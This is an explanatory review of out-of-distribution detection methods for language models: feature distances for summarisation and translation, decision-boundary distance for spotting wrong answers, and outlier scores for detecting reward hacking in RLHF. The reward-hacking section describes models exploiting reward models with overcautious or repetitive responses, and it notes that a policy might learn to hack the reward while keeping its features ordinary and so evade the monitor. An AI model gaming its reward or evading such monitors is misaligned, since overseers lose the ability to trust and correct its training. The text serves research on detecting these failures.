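In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested feature distances on two models with known training data. One was PEGASUS, a summarisation model that they fine-tuned on BBC news articles with short summaries. The other translated English into French. Both models use an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output, so the researchers averaged each part's last-layer features to get one vector for the input and one for the output.

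They scored both vectors with a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC examples and another to 10,000 general web pages, rather than one to each class, then subtracted the squared distance to the web Gaussian from the squared distance to the BBC Gaussian. For the output score, they fitted the BBC Gaussian to the human-written summaries and the web Gaussian to the model's summaries of web pages. They therefore needed no human-written summaries of web pages, and any flaws in the model's summaries increase the contrast with good ones.

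The obvious alternative is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own output. For an output of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

so a model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. The table shows the AUROC for separating BBC articles from other texts. The logistic regression learned to tell the BBC vectors from the web vectors.

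| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

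Perplexity did worse than chance at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident about them than about BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". The regression detected near OOD articles best, but its scores for near and far OOD texts largely overlapped. The relative distance placed other news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, and this ordering is more useful for deciding how much to trust an output.

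For the translation model, the relative distance of the input detected religious text, computing manuals and film subtitles with AUROCs of about 0.96, but failed on legal text, with an AUROC of only 0.389. The legal texts shared 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, more than any other test set. Their translations were also among the best, so a system that withholds bad translations loses little by accepting them.

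Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict summary quality. People rated summaries from four of the datasets on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with each score using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. The entailment score comes from a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary.

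| Score | BBC only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Entailment | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the distances barely predicted which summaries were good. They became useful when the datasets were mixed, probably because they distinguished kinds of text and the model summarised some kinds better than others. Perplexity, by contrast, did poorly on the chat dialogues alone, where its tau fell to 0.068.

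The combined score adds the two percentile ranks, so a summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 60th for distance scores 140. When the system withheld summaries from the highest combined score down, it removed those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first and kept nearly all the news summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. A live system would have to compute the percentiles from a fixed set of past inputs, because otherwise an output's score would depend on the other inputs received that day.

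### The boundary between two tokens

Liu and colleagues avoid needing a reference set by treating each next-token prediction as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. The last layer gives token $v$ a score, or logit, of $w_v^\top z + b_v$, where $z$ is the feature vector, $w_v$ is the token's weight vector and $b_v$ is its bias. The token with the highest logit is the predicted next token.

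The boundary between tokens $a$ and $b$ consists of the points where their logits are equal. It is a flat surface perpendicular to $w_a - w_b$, and moving the features one unit straight towards it changes the gap between the logits by $\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert$. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$D(z; a, b) = \frac{\lvert (w_a - w_b)^\top z + b_a - b_b\rvert}{\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert}.$$

If the logits are 8 and 5 and the norm is 6, the distance is $3/6 = 0.5$. If the norm is 1.5, the distance is 2. The preferred token is about 20 times as probable as the other in both cases ($e^3 \approx 20$), so the distance contains information that the two probabilities don't. The distance to the nearest boundary is exactly how far the features must move to change the preferred token. For other tokens, the distance can underestimate how far the features must move to make that token preferred, because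 a third token may have the highest logit where the features cross the boundary.

The formula comes from fDBD, a detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that Liu and Qin (2024) introduced in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. They found that features of in-distribution images tended to lie further from the classifier's decision boundaries than those of OOD images. But in both groups, features further from the training mean also tended to be further from the boundaries, so an OOD image far from the mean could be as far from the boundaries as an in-distribution image near it. To correct for this, they divided each feature's distance to the boundaries by its distance from the training mean.

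For language models, Liu and colleagues average this ratio over the $k$ most likely alternatives to the preferred token, then over all $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$S = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1k\sum_{c\in\mathcal K_t}\frac{D(z_t; \hat c_t, c)}{\lVert z_t-\mu\rVert},$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the preferred token at step $t$, $\mathcal K_t$ contains the alternatives and $\mu$ is the mean of the training features. A low score suggests a wrong answer. Because nobody can compute $\mu$ from the training text, they replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. In a model whose tokens have no biases, such as Llama-3.2-3B, that point is simply zero.

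### Undecided features and unfamiliar features

Distance to a boundary measures how much the features would have to change to change the next token, and distance to the reference features measures how unlike the reference set the input is. An input can be close to a boundary without being far from the reference features, and vice versa.

Suppose the features have two entries and two tokens have weight vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) with no biases, so the boundary between the tokens is the vertical axis. Suppose also that the reference features have mean (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The features (0.5, 0) are ordinary but only 0.5 units from the boundary. The features (20, 0) are 20 standard deviations from the mean, but they are also 20 units from the boundary, so the choice between the two tokens is clear.

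With $\mu$ at zero, the ratio in the score is 1 at both points. It drops only when features deviate in a direction that doesn't separate the tokens, as at (0.5, 20), where it is about 0.025. Dividing by the distance from the mean therefore captures feature deviation only in such directions. Without biases, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the features and $w_a - w_b$, so the length of the feature vector has no effect.

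A small boundary distance is also ambiguous, which matters more for text than for images. A model about to write "large" may be close to writing "big", and either word would be correct. This uncertainty about wording is aleatoric and does not indicate whether the answer is true.

### Tests on wrong answers

Liu and colleagues used the score to detect hallucination. They counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, including an arithmetic slip, although the term usually means fluent but false output. They tested models that explained their reasoning before answering, using CSQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense), GSM8K (1,319 mathematical word problems) and AQuA (254 multiple-choice algebra questions).

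The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. SelfCheckGPT checks three sampled answers for contradictions, and semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. NCI measures how closely the features align with the weight vector of the preferred token.

| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
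| Llama-3.2-3B: SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: boundary distance | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: SelfCheckGPT | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: semantic entropy | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
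| Qwen-2.5-7B: boundary distance | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

Boundary distance was the best score in all six comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. It also beat perplexity on all three datasets with Qwen-3-32B, the largest model tested, by 0.037 to 0.115. It needs only one answer and adds less than 1 millisecond to the 32 milliseconds Llama takes per token. The choice of $k$ hardly matters. On CSQA with Llama, AUROC was 0.686 with one alternative, 0.692 with 1,000 and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary.

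These are still weak detectors. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.782 would catch about 29% of wrong answers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The comparison also leaves out distance to a reference set, so it can't show whether boundary distance or feature deviation is the better sign of a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Long answers can dilute the signal, since one wrong number among fifty tokens barely affects the average. Liu and colleagues argue that a model usually stays uncertain for several tokens after an unlikely one, which would limit the dilution. Their results with randomly sampled answers are consistent with this, since the AUROC on CSQA stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 at every level of randomness they tried.

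### Responses that exploit a reward model

Feature deviation has a more specialised use during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses, and training then pushes a language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the scores keep rising but people would like the responses less. It is a distribution shift caused by training itself, which moves the language model towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

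Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that compresses each response into a short latent vector before scoring it. For a preferred response $x^w$ and a rejected one $x^l$ with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, training maximises

$$\log s(r_w - r_l) - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(x^w) + \mathrm{KL}(x^l)\big],$$

where $s$ is the logistic function and KL measures how far the distribution of a response's latent vector is from a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards predicting the human preference. The KL terms penalise any other information in the vector, such as length when it has no bearing on quality.

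One study used the language model's own responses from before reinforcement learning as its reference set. GPT-4 then labeled later responses as hacked if they were excessively cautious, missed the point of the request or repeated themselves. Most of the responses labeled as hacked were outliers in the latent space.

To track this during training, they grouped the new responses into clusters, multiplied each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the nearest old response, and added up the results to get an index. If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form one at a distance of 5, the index is $9 + 50 = 59$. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, which could serve as a signal to stop training.

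The extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance to the old responses. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets, hacked responses had much larger distances than normal ones. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under a Gaussian, and use the share of outliers to measure how severe the hacking is. The accuracy of this measure depends on the Gaussian assumption. They remove extreme old responses to make the assumption fit better, but this can cause more than 1% of ordinary responses to count as outliers. Conformal p-values from held-out old responses would avoid both problems.

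The method also subtracts a multiple of the distance from the reward. With a multiplier of 0.1, a distance of 10 reduces a reward of 8 to 7. The usual penalty keeps the probability of each token close to its old value, which discourages new wording even when the content is good. In tests with Llama2-7B on requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the distance penalty in 57% of comparisons and the one trained with the usual penalty in 13%, and the remaining 30% were ties.

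Miao and colleagues also cite the low share of outliers under their penalty as evidence that it reduces hacking. This is partly circular because the penalty directly punishes outliers. A language model trained with this penalty might learn to exploit the reward while keeping its latent vectors ordinary, and the distance would then no longer reveal the hacking. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence, although GPT-4 also labelled the hacked responses.

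The link between outliers and hacking depends on the representation. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Even in the compressed space, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance clearly separated hacked from normal responses in the one setting where these distances were compared. The GPT-4 labels also cover fairly blatant faults, so a polished but false response might be labeled normal and have an ordinary latent vector.

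Some newer work trains classifiers on examples of hacking instead of looking for outliers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) breaks a language model's activations into simpler features and trains linear classifiers to recognise hacking from them at each token. The signal often appeared before the hacking was visible in the final output. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls this signal "unmaskable", which is too strong for a method tested on a single benchmark. The monitoring paper warns that its classifiers may be unstable under distribution shift. A distance score needs no examples of hacking, so it is more likely to catch a new kind, as long as that kind changes the features.

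### False answers on familiar topics

A language model can give a false answer to a familiar question. If its training text repeated a popular misconception thousands of times, the prompt has ordinary features and the model may assign a high probability to the false answer, so feature deviation and boundary distance can both fail to detect the error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such misconceptions, boundary distance had an AUROC of 0.678 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.638 for perplexity, so boundary distance would still miss many confident false answers.

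A model can also answer correctly when an input has unusual features. The question "Every blick is a dran, and Tom is a blick. Is Tom a dran?" contains words that no reference set includes, but a model that has learned to follow such arguments will answer it correctly. A detector that withheld the answer because of the question's unusual features would be withholding a correct answer.

Average results can hide both problems. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 5% of 1,000 familiar prompts and 30% of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and a distance score separates the two groups perfectly but ranks the answers within each group at random. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is then 0.72, about as high as many figures in the hallucination tests. Anyone evaluating such a detector should therefore report its AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar prompts.
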